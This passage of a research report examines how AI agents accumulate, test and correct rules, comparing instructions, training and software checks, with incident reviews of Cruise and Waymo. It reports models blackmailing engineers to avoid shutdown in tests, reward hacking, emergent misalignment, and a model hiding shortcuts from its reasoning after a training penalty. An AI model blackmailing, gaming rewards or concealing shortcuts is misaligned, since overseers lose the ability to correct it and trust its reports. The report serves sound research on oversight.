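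The people had no recent experience of their game, and most improved within about a dozen rounds. In the cat game, for example, all nine players got better at closing off escape routes. The agents played 128 rounds, but their improvements were erratic and often disappeared. They wrote down sensible principles, such as checking for threats and keeping future moves available, but didn't consistently use them when choosing a move. The game was the same each time, so a rule can fail even when it doesn't have to transfer to a new task, if the agent writes it down without applying it.

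## What happens as rules accumulate, and how can the harmful ones be found?

An agent that writes a lesson after every failure may soon have hundreds of lessons. Even if they are all correct, the agent may not follow every one. If some are wrong, someone has to find them, because a bad lesson that the agent reads before every task can spoil far more runs than the failure that prompted it.

### Following many rules at once

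*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that as the number of instructions grew, the share of answers that satisfied every instruction fell steadily, while the share of individual instructions followed fell much less. Much of this difference arises because breaking one instruction is enough to make an answer non-compliant. If a model follows each rule 98% of the time and its lapses are independent, it will follow every rule in 82% of its answers when there are 10 rules, but in only 20% when there are 80.

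*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a larger test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, who gave 20 models between 10 and 500 rules about words to include in an answer. The strongest models followed the rules well up to a certain number, then declined more sharply. The review *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports an experiment with five models and 10 to 160 rules. By 80 rules, almost every answer from every model broke at least one.

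Part of the decline comes from conflicts. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) scores pairs of instructions by how hard it is to follow both, and the average score rises with the number of instructions. Checking pairs misses conflicts that arise only among three or more rules. For example, a model can satisfy any two of the rules "at least 100 words", "at most five sentences" and "at most ten words per sentence", but not all three.

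*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) also attributes the problem to interference between instructions, and tests a remedy. A language model rewrites the list once, grouping related instructions, merging duplicates and noting which instruction takes precedence in a conflict. The rewrite helped weaker models more, perhaps because stronger ones already work out the structure themselves.

These experiments mostly use rules about the form of an answer, which apply every time. Many lessons in a playbook don't apply to the current task, so the agent has fewer to follow at once but must pick out the relevant ones. Following rules also gets harder in long runs. According to *Instruction Capacity*, models follow even a single constraint less well as a conversation goes on, and the decline is steeper with several constraints.

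### A playbook that only grew

In *DeepEdu-F*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied a version of ACE that could add entries to its playbook but never change or remove them. The agent learned from 1,000 examples in FiNER, a financial benchmark. On 500 validation questions, each requiring four labels, its accuracy peaked at 56.95% after 150 examples. By the end, the playbook had 919 entries and accuracy had fallen to 6.85%.

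At the end, most of the agent's answers failed on format. The scoring program couldn't find a final answer in 359 of the 500, and another 94 had the wrong number of labels, compared with 88 and 9 at the peak. If malformed answers earned no marks, the agent got 71% of the labels right in its well-formed answers at the peak and 73% at the end. So it had probably lost track of its output instructions without becoming worse at finance, although the questions it still answered properly may have been easier.

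Nguyen and colleagues suspect that irrelevant and competing lessons made the task instructions harder to follow. But the playbook had also reached about 147,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), and the experiment can't separate the effect of those lessons from the effect of length alone.

The lessons didn't stop similar mistakes from recurring either. In a separate run of 500 tasks on Formula, another financial benchmark, the agent failed 142 times, and 115 of those failures resembled at least one later failure. Nguyen and colleagues judged resemblance by how similar the written diagnoses were. They didn't measure how often such failures would have recurred without any lessons.

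### The same procedure can write good and bad playbooks

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, tested whether playbooks help by comparing agents with and without them. They used ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet with three open models on WebShop, ALFWorld and AppWorld, a simulation in which agents write code to operate nine apps. For each combination, they built three playbooks from the same training tasks in different orders.

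The table shows task success out of 100 for four of the ACE combinations. In AppWorld, the Reflector received either only a pass or fail result for the whole task or the result of each of the task's tests. The last column gives the result of Pham and colleagues' selection method.

| Model and tasks | No playbook | The three playbooks | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, AppWorld, each test result | 78.4 | 82.5, 58.9, 30.0 | 84.3 |
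| Qwen3.8-27B, AppWorld, pass or fail only | 78.4 | 31.2, 17.7, 8.7 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, ALFWorld | 74.9 | 97.5, 93.8, 77.9 | 97.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, WebShop | 43.8 | 24.3, 34.5, 38.3 | 49.6 |

In the first row, one playbook helped and two did serious harm, even though the same model wrote all three from the same tasks. The worst playbook in the second row lowered the agent's score by 69.6 points. Re-evaluating a playbook changed its score by at most 5 points, so these differences are much larger than the noise. Dynamic Cheatsheet was also unstable: with the 9B model on WebShop, one of its playbooks raised the score by 13.2 points and another lowered it by 14.0.

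One rule in a harmful AppWorld playbook told the agent to "always pass a concrete, non-empty string literal as the answer argument" when calling the command that ends a task. The rule is too broad because it lacks the condition "if the task asks for an answer". Many tasks don't, and the agent fails them if it gives one. With this rule and 13 related lessons in the playbook, the agent gave an answer on 69.0% of tasks that didn't ask for one, compared with 37.5% without them.

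ACE's Reflector tagged this rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. Every task ends with the same command, so the rule could be tagged often. The Reflector's input showed that the agent had followed the rule, but not whether the run would have gone better without it. The Reflector also wrote the rule without information on which tests the agent had failed. When Pham and colleagues supplied the test results, it wrote no such rule.

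Removing the lessons with the worst tags doesn't reliably fix a harmful playbook. ACE's first playbook was harmful in four combinations, and in three of those it remained harmful after Pham and colleagues used the tags to remove lessons. Across 81 groups of lessons, the rank correlation between tags and measured effects was only 0.21, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. However, the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, mostly tagged its harmful rules as harmful.

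### Testing lessons at random

Pham and colleagues' selection method works like a randomised trial. It measures how each group of lessons affects the agent's success, without asking a model whether the lessons are good.

A program first sorts a playbook's lessons into eight blocks of related lessons. Before each practice run, it decides at random whether to include each block, with an even chance either way. The agent then does the task with whatever lessons it receives. A block's estimated effect is the agent's success rate in runs with the block minus its success rate in runs without it. In symbols, the effect of block *j* is

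θⱼ = average over T of [V(T with *j*) − V(T)]

where T is a random selection of the other blocks and V is the agent's average success when it receives the selected blocks.

As a made-up example, suppose an agent does 400 practice runs with a playbook of three blocks and succeeds in 240 of them.

| Block | Success with it | Success without it | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up account numbers | 130 of 200 (65%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | +10 points |
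| How to end a task | 90 of 200 (45%) | 150 of 200 (75%) | −30 points |
| Reading long lists | 121 of 200 (60.5%) | 119 of 200 (59.5%) | +1 point |

All three rows come from the same 400 runs. The harmful block about ending a task doesn't distort the other estimates much, because it appears about as often in runs with the account-number block as in runs without it. Each estimate has a standard error of about 5 points, so the account-number block probably helps, while the block about long lists may do nothing.

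The method tests blocks rather than single lessons because measuring one lesson's effect with a standard error of half a point would take about 38,400 runs. But removing a bad block can also remove a good lesson. The estimates also average over runs with and without the other blocks, so if a block adds 10 points only when another block is present, its estimated effect is 5.

For each of the three playbooks, the program keeps the blocks with positive estimates, starting with the best, until they take up 40% of the original playbook's length. It then scores seven options on fresh practice runs: the three shortened playbooks, the three complete ones, and no playbook. The agent gets the option with the highest score.

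Across 19 combinations of memory system, model and benchmark, agents averaged 66.9 after this selection. They averaged 55.5 with a complete playbook, 54.1 with no playbook, and 53.8 with lessons selected using the system's own tags or usage counts. With ACE, the selected option never scored more than 0.8 points below no playbook.

Most of the gain came from the last step. Choosing the best complete playbook, or none if that scored higher, already gave 66.4. A developer who can't test blocks can therefore get nearly all the benefit by growing several playbooks and comparing them with an empty one. Testing blocks helped more when every playbook did harm, as in the WebShop row of the earlier table, and when ACE's playbooks had grown for up to twice as many passes through the training tasks. In nine combinations of the latter kind, it scored 3.1 points higher than choosing among complete playbooks.

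Both methods need practice tasks with a measured outcome. When Pham and colleagues had a language model judge success instead, the selected lessons failed in both AppWorld combinations they highlight. The practice tasks also have to resemble the real ones. On AppWorld, where the practice tasks came from a different part of the benchmark, the playbook selected with Dynamic Cheatsheet did up to 7.1 points worse than no playbook. Selection also takes several thousand runs for each combination, including the runs that grow the playbooks.

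Such a test would be especially likely to remove a rule written after an incident. The disk-space agent might do 600 ordinary clean-ups without meeting a folder that holds the only copy of something, since failures this rare need far larger samples to show up. The test would then show the drawbacks of "Ask before deleting data unless you have confirmed that another copy exists" and none of its benefits, and the program would remove the rule. To prevent this, the company would have to add practice cases in which a folder holds the only copy of something, and count deleting that copy as a failure.

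### Errors that return after deletion

Deleting a bad rule may not be enough. If a developer deletes the rule about non-empty strings, the agent's records still contain many runs in which it followed that rule, some of them successful. A model that reads those records for lessons could write the rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*.

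Their evidence that errors pass from one rule to the next is indirect. They flagged a rule as suspect if the agent's success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on test tasks where it retrieved the rule than on other tasks. In most of the six settings, rules written from runs that had used a suspect rule were more likely to be suspect. The largest difference was 55 percentage points. But an agent may retrieve certain rules mainly for hard tasks, and it may then retrieve the rules written from those tasks for other hard tasks. That would produce the same pattern even if no errors passed between rules.

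The comparison of what agents should store provides stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues gave three models ten rounds of practice on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld (a set of simulated science experiments), then tested them on held-out tasks. The table gives the average success rate over the three benchmarks.

| What the agent stored | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B | Average |
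|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.0% | 44.5% | 53.4% | 40.6% |
| Rules | 33.0% | 52.3% | 61.6% | 49.0% |
| Trajectories | 35.6% | 59.6% | 65.2% | 53.5% |
| Rules and trajectories | 25.3% | 55.1% | 67.6% | 49.3% |
| Trajectories, with fresh guidance for each task | 43.9% | 67.5% | 68.2% | 59.9% |

Storing rules worked better on average than storing nothing, but worse than storing trajectories in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. Storing rules as well as trajectories hurt Llama and Qwen but helped Gemma, the most capable of the three, so the harm seems to depend on the model.

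The last row shows Wang and colleagues' own design, which they call Anti-Persistence. The agent keeps the trajectory and result of every practice run but no rules. Before a new task, it looks up how similar tasks went and chooses how to use its experience. It can read up to five relevant trajectories directly, or a language model can turn them into guidance. That guidance may describe actions to copy, lay out a plan, or warn against mistakes made in failed runs. The agent uses the guidance once, then discards it.

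Guidance written for a known task doesn't have to specify in advance where it will apply, which is one of the hardest parts of writing a rule. Wang and colleagues compared this design, which discards the guidance, with a version that stored it for later tasks. Storing it lowered success in all four settings, by 28.0 and 12.3 points for Llama and by 3.3 and 6.7 points for Qwen.

Checking rules before storing them had mixed results. On WebShop, when GPT-5.5 screened each new rule, the success rate of an agent that relied on stored rules rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. Adding the same screened rules to the fresh-guidance design lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. Wang and colleagues report no measure of uncertainty for these figures, but the drop suggests that a rule can pass screening and still reduce an agent's success.

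*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) also supports keeping the original records. Its agents repeatedly rewrote their experience into general lessons, which helped at first but then became less useful, and could become worse than no memory. The same trajectories produced different lessons when the agent updated its memory on a different schedule. On a series of puzzles, agents that could choose whether to rewrite their records mostly left them alone, and were twice as accurate as agents that had to rewrite them.

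Fresh guidance has disadvantages for a company that has just had an incident. There is no standing rule to inspect, and the agent benefits from the incident only if it retrieves the incident's trajectory, which a search for similar tasks may miss. Old errors can also return, because discarded guidance affects the trajectories the agent keeps.

### Checking a lesson against its source

Another option is to keep the lesson but let the agent look up the run it came from. Lee and colleagues built their memory system this way after examining 355 failures on tasks the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one and attributed 52% of the failures to a stored lesson the agent had followed.

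| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| The lesson was wrong | 70 |
| The lesson was valid but didn't apply to this task | 41 |
| The agent misused a valid lesson | 45 |
| The agent overlooked a better lesson | 28 |
| No link to any lesson | 171 |

Only 70 of these failures came from a false lesson. Deleting false lessons would leave the 41 cases in which the lesson was out of scope and the 45 in which the agent applied a lesson badly.

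In Lee and colleagues' system, each lesson links to a summary of its source run and to the full trajectory. The agent reads all the lessons at the start and is instructed to open the source when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run. One wrong lesson, written by an older system, was that a household task involving a lamp ends once the object is beside the lit lamp. The agent followed this lesson and failed a task it normally solved, although the trajectory behind the lesson contradicted it.

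The agent failed 4.5% of the tasks it usually solved without memory when it had both the lessons and the sources, and 6.5% when it had the same lessons alone. It failed 9.7% when it was run again without memory, so some failures that seem to be caused by a lesson are ordinary variation. Average scores were 90.2 with the sources, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 79.5 without memory.

The sources helped most when the agent had a reason to doubt its plan. When it opened one after an action had failed or a lesson had seemed doubtful, it scored 10.4 points higher than the agent with lessons alone, compared with 3.7 points higher when nothing had gone wrong. An agent that confidently follows a bad rule may never check the sources. The disk-space agent had no error message to prompt a check, since the deletion worked.

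### Revising, merging and deleting

Nguyen and colleagues tested several ways of maintaining a playbook, using a small 4-billion-parameter model. Each row in the table is an addition to the version of ACE that could only add entries. "Deletion" covers entries that were tagged mostly as harmful or never tagged. The AppWorld column averages four measures of success.

| Addition | FiNER | Formula | AppWorld |
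|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 70.0% | 9.3% |
| Revision | 56.0% | 76.0% | 10.8% |
| Merging | 60.0% | 78.0% | 11.3% |
| Deletion | 59.5% | 73.0% | 14.3% |
| All three | 54.0% | 74.0% | 11.8% |
| Record of confirmed failures | 57.9% | 78.0% | 11.4% |
| All three and the record | 59.7% | 80.5% | 16.3% |

The first FiNER score is far above 6.85% because Nguyen and colleagues tested the version of each playbook that scored best in validation. Saving earlier versions and going back to the best one therefore prevented the collapse without editing.

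Each kind of editing helped on its own, but allowing all three was worse than the best single one on every benchmark. More freedom to edit also gives the model more chances to damage a useful entry. Results improved again when the Reflector could read earlier failures that a program had confirmed against the correct answers. Each configuration was trained only once, and Pham and colleagues' results show that playbooks can vary a lot between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

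Revising a rule can keep the part that is useful. Adding "if the task asks for an answer" to the rule about non-empty strings would correct it and keep the advice for tasks that need an answer. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to GUIDE the Group* that conditions like this accounted for most of the improvement in a playbook for an AI facilitator, which joins three-person text discussions and decides when to speak.

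Their system edits individual rules and tests the new playbook against the previous one. The facilitator responds to the same moment in a recorded conversation twice, once with each playbook. A judge model picks the better response without being told which playbook produced it. The system then assigns a label of helpful, harmful or neutral to each rule the facilitator cited. These labels have a better basis than ACE's tags because they come from a comparison with what the facilitator would otherwise have done.

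Liu and colleagues compared the final playbook's 53 rules with instructions they had written by hand, which the system had never seen. The playbook covered 47 of those instructions, but only 10 in the same form. Most of the rest had more precise conditions. For example, in place of a vague instruction not to disrupt a productive discussion, the playbook had rules to stay silent during rapid exchanges and to wait when one participant had just asked another a question. The judge preferred the new playbook's decisions 61.4% of the time, counting ties as half. In live discussions, participants reported less friction than earlier groups had with the handwritten instructions, though Liu and colleagues didn't randomly assign groups to the two versions.

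The new playbook also lost some safeguards that should always apply, including a ten-minute limit and a rule that a negotiated sum must be split into whole numbers. The share of negotiations ending in a valid split fell from 84.6% to 76.8%. That drop could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect from losing such a rule.

The same could happen to the disk-space agent's rule about confirming another copy. If the agent asks about many old folders that turn out to be worthless, someone may add an exception for folders that nobody has changed in a year. The agent would then ask fewer needless questions, but it would again be free to delete "old-backup". If the rule linked to the incident that led to it, the person adding the exception could check whether it would allow the same deletion.

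## Does it matter whether the fix is an instruction, training or a software check?

A company that has settled on a rule can add it to the agent's instructions, train the model to follow it, or enforce it with a separate program. The choice may affect which future runs the rule changes.

### Instructions that the agent always sees

An agent sees a standing instruction at every step, including the many steps where it is irrelevant. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the simulated store WebShop, where an agent running on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, had a playbook written by ACE. Three of the playbook's rules were about recovering from failures such as searches that keep returning nothing useful. They were reasonable advice for an agent whose searches had failed, but this agent had already found a matching product, and it went on comparing alternatives and never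 bought anything.

When the researchers removed the lessons about failures from ACE's playbooks, the average WebShop score rose from 0.335 to 0.391 out of 1. On Mind2Web Replay, where agents work through recorded tasks on websites, the average share of steps completed rose from 56.2% to 64.3%. The lessons therefore did more harm than good on average, although they would have helped in some cases.

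Sentry stores such lessons but shows them to the agent only when it needs them. It runs alongside the agent and looks at the agent's last five steps. If the agent writes an action in a form the environment can't accept, Sentry prompts it to rewrite the action. Otherwise, a language model checks whether the agent is repeating itself, has stalled, or is relying on something it hasn't observed. If so, Sentry labels the failure, retrieves up to five lessons from similar failures, and gives them to the agent. It then monitors the next ten steps and stores a new lesson only if the agent has recovered. In effect, Sentry decides whether the "in situations of type S" part of the rule applies, which the agent would otherwise have to judge at every step.

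The table gives results on 50 tasks per benchmark, separate from the 50 used to build the first lessons. ACE and the full version of Sentry kept learning during the test.

| What the agent had | WebShop score | Mind2Web Replay steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.186 | 42.1% |
| ACE's playbook | 0.335 | 56.2% |
| Sentry without stored lessons | 0.251 | 53.3% |
| Sentry with a fixed set of lessons, shown only after a failure | 0.364 | 65.1% |
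| The same, with all the lessons also shown throughout | 0.296 | 59.9% |
| Sentry, still learning | 0.495 | 72.9% |
| ACE and Sentry together | 0.555 | 78.9% |

The two versions with a fixed set of lessons differ only in whether the agent also sees the whole set all the time. Showing the whole set lowered both results, even though the agent still received the relevant lessons after each failure. The comparison doesn't show why. The agent may have misapplied the lessons or handled the extra text poorly.

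Ji and colleagues also ran an executed counterfactual. At 200 points where Sentry was about to give advice, they continued the run once with the advice and once without it. The agent recovered from the immediate problem in 60.5% of the runs with advice and 33.5% of those without. The final score was higher with the advice in 74 pairs, lower in 25, and the same in 101. They used Sentry's own model to judge whether the agent had recovered, and human annotators agreed with its judgements in 81.8% of the cases they checked.

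Badly timed advice was worse than none. In a separate test on 100 WebShop tasks, the agent scored 0.170 without help, 0.468 with the normal version of Sentry, and 0.136 with a version that gave advice at every scheduled check, whether or not anything was wrong.

Most of these results come from one small model, and the only other model tested was GPT-OSS-120B. The approach also depends on the failure being visible during the run. The disk-space agent's deletion worked, so Sentry probably wouldn't have intervened. For an irreversible action, the trigger has to be the action the agent is about to take, because any sign of a problem would appear only after the folder was gone.

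### Training that spreads

Developers who fine-tune a model (train it further on new examples) choose the examples, but they can't directly set the scope of the rule it learns. The model may learn something broader than they intended.

Training a model to follow a narrow rule may also change how it behaves in unrelated situations, which is one reason Anthropic prefers judgement to rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, gives the example of a model trained to recommend professional help whenever someone discusses an emotional topic, even in unusual cases where this isn't in the person's interest. The model might come to see itself as something that "cares more about covering myself than meeting the needs of the person", and could then behave differently in conversations that have nothing to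 do with emotions. Similarly, a model trained to ask before every deletion might learn to avoid blame by passing decisions to people, and start asking before it renames a file.

The constitution presents this as Anthropic's present understanding and includes no experiment to support it. The best-known evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow subject makes a model misbehave far outside it. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 after fine-tuning models on code with security holes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course. The code alone therefore can't explain the effect, and the apparent purpose of writing it seems to matter.

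The 2026 paper supports an explanation close to the constitution's. It identifies a pattern of internal activity that is common to harmful training in four unrelated subjects and was already present before fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model without the harmful training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Harmful training may therefore strengthen a character that the model could already play.

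Other researchers are less sure how to interpret the effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls its cause contested and cites work in which the measured rate changed substantially when different judges scored the same answers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misbehaviour as broad but uneven across questions. Rao, Gong and colleagues (*An Emergent Mirage*, 2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data.

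The effects of narrow training don't always spread this far. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on coding tasks where they could earn points by cheating. The models learned a wide range of cheating strategies and a slight tendency to prefer them to honest attempts, but they didn't become egregiously misaligned in general.

These experiments trained models on bad behaviour, whereas a company correcting an agent would train it on good behaviour. Good behaviour can spread too. OpenAI mixed a small amount of data about beneficial traits into a model's ordinary training, and the model improved on dozens of tests of deception, harmful advice and other problems, even when the added data came from a single domain.

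Even a harmless habit can spread beyond the setting it was trained for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains why the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. One cause was a reward meant for an optional "Nerdy" personality. According to The Deep Feed (2026), the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate without that personality selected as with it. Some of the rewarded answers had ended up in later training data, so the models learned the habit without its link to the personality.

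### Teaching the reason with the correction

Training a model on reasons as well as actions can influence what it learns. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem Anthropic had found in tests with fictional dilemmas, where models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses reduced the blackmail rate in one test from 22% to 15%, and adding the ethical reasoning behind the same responses reduced it to 3%.

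Clauday also reports that a small dataset in which the AI advises people facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as a dataset about 28 times larger that imitated the test. Training on close copies of a failure therefore isn't necessarily the best way to correct it.

Training can also appear to work better than it does. According to a passage of Anthropic's account reposted by MarketNews, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial scenarios of this kind, but in situations far from those scenarios it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. A company that trained its agent on hundreds of variations of the "old-backup" incident and then tested it on more of them could likewise overestimate how well the training had worked.

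The effect of training also depends on what the model has already learned. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing how they were meant to behave, then fine-tuned them. Two models given identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had seen first. A company that repeats an old correction on a new model therefore can't assume that the correction will affect the same range of behaviour.

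### A penalty that hid the problem

Training can also change the evidence that developers use to judge whether it worked. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that a penalty at Google for taking shortcuts (earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the relevant passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

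During training, terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the penalty by reading the model's reasoning would have thought it was working.

Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. The number taken silently would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The real numbers may differ, because features of a solution are an indirect measure of shortcuts.

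In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. The affected run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ in a larger run.

Anthropic has made a similar mistake, accidentally training against a model's chain of thought (CoT), its written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and was at least the second such incident at the company.

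### Fixed rules and the programs that enforce them

Askell and colleagues also argue for fixed rules. People can see in advance what a rule requires and can easily tell when a model has broken it. A rule doesn't depend on the good sense of whoever follows it, and it is harder to talk a model out of following one. The constitution recommends rules when mistakes would be very costly, when individual judgement may not be reliable enough, or when flexibility would invite manipulation.

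It therefore includes seven absolute prohibitions, such as never giving serious help to people trying to make weapons capable of mass casualties. Askell and colleagues accept that following these rules will occasionally be the wrong choice, but consider the reliability worth it.

Those prohibitions still depend on how a model behaves after training. A software check can be more predictable because it works outside the model. A permission limit might prevent the agent's account from deleting anything outside a folder for scratch files. A confirmation step holds each deletion until a person approves it. If an agent follows a written rule 98% of the time and makes 500 deletions a year that the rule covers, it will break the rule about ten times a year. A program that reliably recognises delete commands will stop all 500, even if somebody has replaced the model or tricked it into ignoring its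 instructions. The action hierarchy used in safety engineering ranks guards above warnings for the same reason.

However, the program can act only on conditions its developers specified. Ji and colleagues tested AgentGuard, a monitor that warns an agent under fixed conditions, such as when it repeats an action three times with no visible progress. In one shopping task, the warning helped an agent escape a loop of searches. In a later task, the agent was correctly selecting product options, which left the page unchanged. The same warning appeared, and the agent left the page and bought the item without those options. If the program had blocked the selections instead of warning about them, the agent couldn't have made the correct purchase.

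The overall results were also mixed. AgentGuard raised the agent's average WebShop score from 0.170 to 0.258, but on AppWorld's simulated apps the agent passed 25.1% of tests with it and 25.6% without it.

Checks work best when a program can verify the condition directly. In Sentry, asking the agent to rewrite an invalid action fixed the problem 92.6% of the time, because the environment immediately accepts or rejects the new one. It resolved only 64.0% of cases where the agent had stalled or was repeating itself, which take more judgement to detect and correct.

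For the disk-space agent, a program can easily recognise a standard delete command. It can also look for a second copy in the backup catalogue, but if the catalogue wrongly lists one, the program will allow the deletion it was meant to prevent. It can't identify a folder without a copy as worthless unless somebody has marked it that way. It also won't detect the agent destroying records by overwriting them unless its developers planned for that too.

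A strict limit also rules out sensible exceptions. If the disk is about to fill up at three in the morning and stop the company's mail, an agent that can't delete anything without approval has to wait for somebody to wake up. A confirmation step leaves room for human judgement, but only while the person approving the requests still reads them. Blocking an action keeps a folder safe, but an agent stopped partway through moving a mail server may leave the server unusable.

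### Undoing the change and testing it

A developer can delete an instruction in seconds, but an agent that learns from its old runs may write it again. A developer can switch off a software check just as quickly, and the agent then has the permissions it had before the check was added.

Reversing training is harder. The company can return to the earlier weights if it kept them, but it then loses everything else the model has learned since. Training the side effect away may not work well. Earlier researchers reported that a little more training quickly reversed emergent misalignment, but in Rao and colleagues' experiments most of this rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for response length. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also reports that editing the weights after fine-tuning left the underlying tendency in place.

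A software check is the easiest to test at first, because developers can run it on old logs. But they need new runs to find out what an agent would do after being blocked. Testing an instruction takes new runs from the start, both in situations where the rule applies and in similar ones where it doesn't.

For training, the tests also have to cover behaviour that nobody meant to change. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* presents a benchmark that measures eight kinds of misbehaviour before and after fine-tuning, along with general ability and willingness to refuse requests. For each kind of harmful training, it includes a model trained on similar but harmless data. Without that comparison, developers couldn't tell whether a change came from the content of the training or from fine-tuning itself.

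| | Instruction | Training | Software check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Set by the wording, but the agent decides at each step whether the rule applies | Set indirectly by the examples, and by what the model had already learned | Set exactly by the program's conditions, and limited to what it can detect |
| Side effects | Can distract the agent when the rule doesn't apply | Can change unrelated behaviour or hide the original problem | Can stop legitimate work, leave a task half finished or overload the people who approve requests |
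| Ease of reversal | Easy, if the agent doesn't relearn the rule from old runs | Hard, unless the company kept the earlier weights and can give up later training | Easy, though it can't undo any harm caused by blocked actions |
| Ease of testing | Moderate: needs repeated runs with and without the rule | Hard: needs tests far outside the subject of the correction | Easy on old logs, but needs new runs to see how the agent responds to a block |

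## What did developers change after real incidents, and did it hold?

Developers have published reviews of several real failures, stating what would have prevented each one and what they changed. Two of the four cases below involve driverless cars, which count as agents here because their software observes the road and chooses what to do. The third is a chatbot update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, and the fourth covers agents that exceeded their tasks during tests in 2026.

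### Cruise and the car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. The Cruise car braked hard and steered right but still hit the pedestrian. It stopped, then tried to pull over out of traffic, dragging the pedestrian forward.

Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, since a car standing in a traffic lane endangers others. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose between pulling over and staying put according to who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case the software could have kept the car where it was, but it wrongly classified the impact as coming from the side and pulled over. Cruise traced the problem to collisions with a pedestrian who is low on the ground in front of the car.

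Cruise updated its collision-detection software and reported that with the update the car "would have remained stationary" on 2 October. That would have prevented the dragging, though not the first impact. Cruise also spent about three weeks reviewing old driving data and simulating comparable situations, and estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

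The report doesn't include an estimate of how often an updated car would stay in a traffic lane when pulling over would have been safer. A car that never moved after any collision would also have remained stationary on 2 October, so the counterfactual alone can't show that the new rule has the right scope. The recall was also narrower than the regulator's concerns, because it changed how cars respond after a collision and did nothing to prevent one. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, was investigating two reported crashes involving pedestrians and two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

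Cruise had paused its driverless fleet on 26 October. It installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless ones before they returned to service. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), filed for a later recall, gives 14 May 2024 as the date supervised driving restarted.

Supervised driving could hardly have tested the fix. Showing an improvement takes about three times the average interval between failures, which here means 30 million to 300 million miles without a recurrence. Cruise's competitor Waymo was driving around two million miles a week in October 2025, and even at that rate the test would take between 15 weeks and nearly three years. A supervisor might also take the wheel after a collision before the software had chosen what to do. For a failure this rare, evidence that the fix works has to come mainly from simulation, and its strength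 depends on how well the simulated collisions match real ones.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses.

The cause was a conflict between two sensible rules, one to stop for school buses and one not to block them. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had for some time had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, without causing this problem. Then a software release in August changed how the cars predicted what other road users were about to do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus now calculated that they were in its way, and moved. Neither rule had changed, so a review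 of the rules alone before the release would probably have missed the danger.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The update stopped the software from ranking "keep out of the way" above "stay put for a school bus". Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. It formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, after updating all of them.

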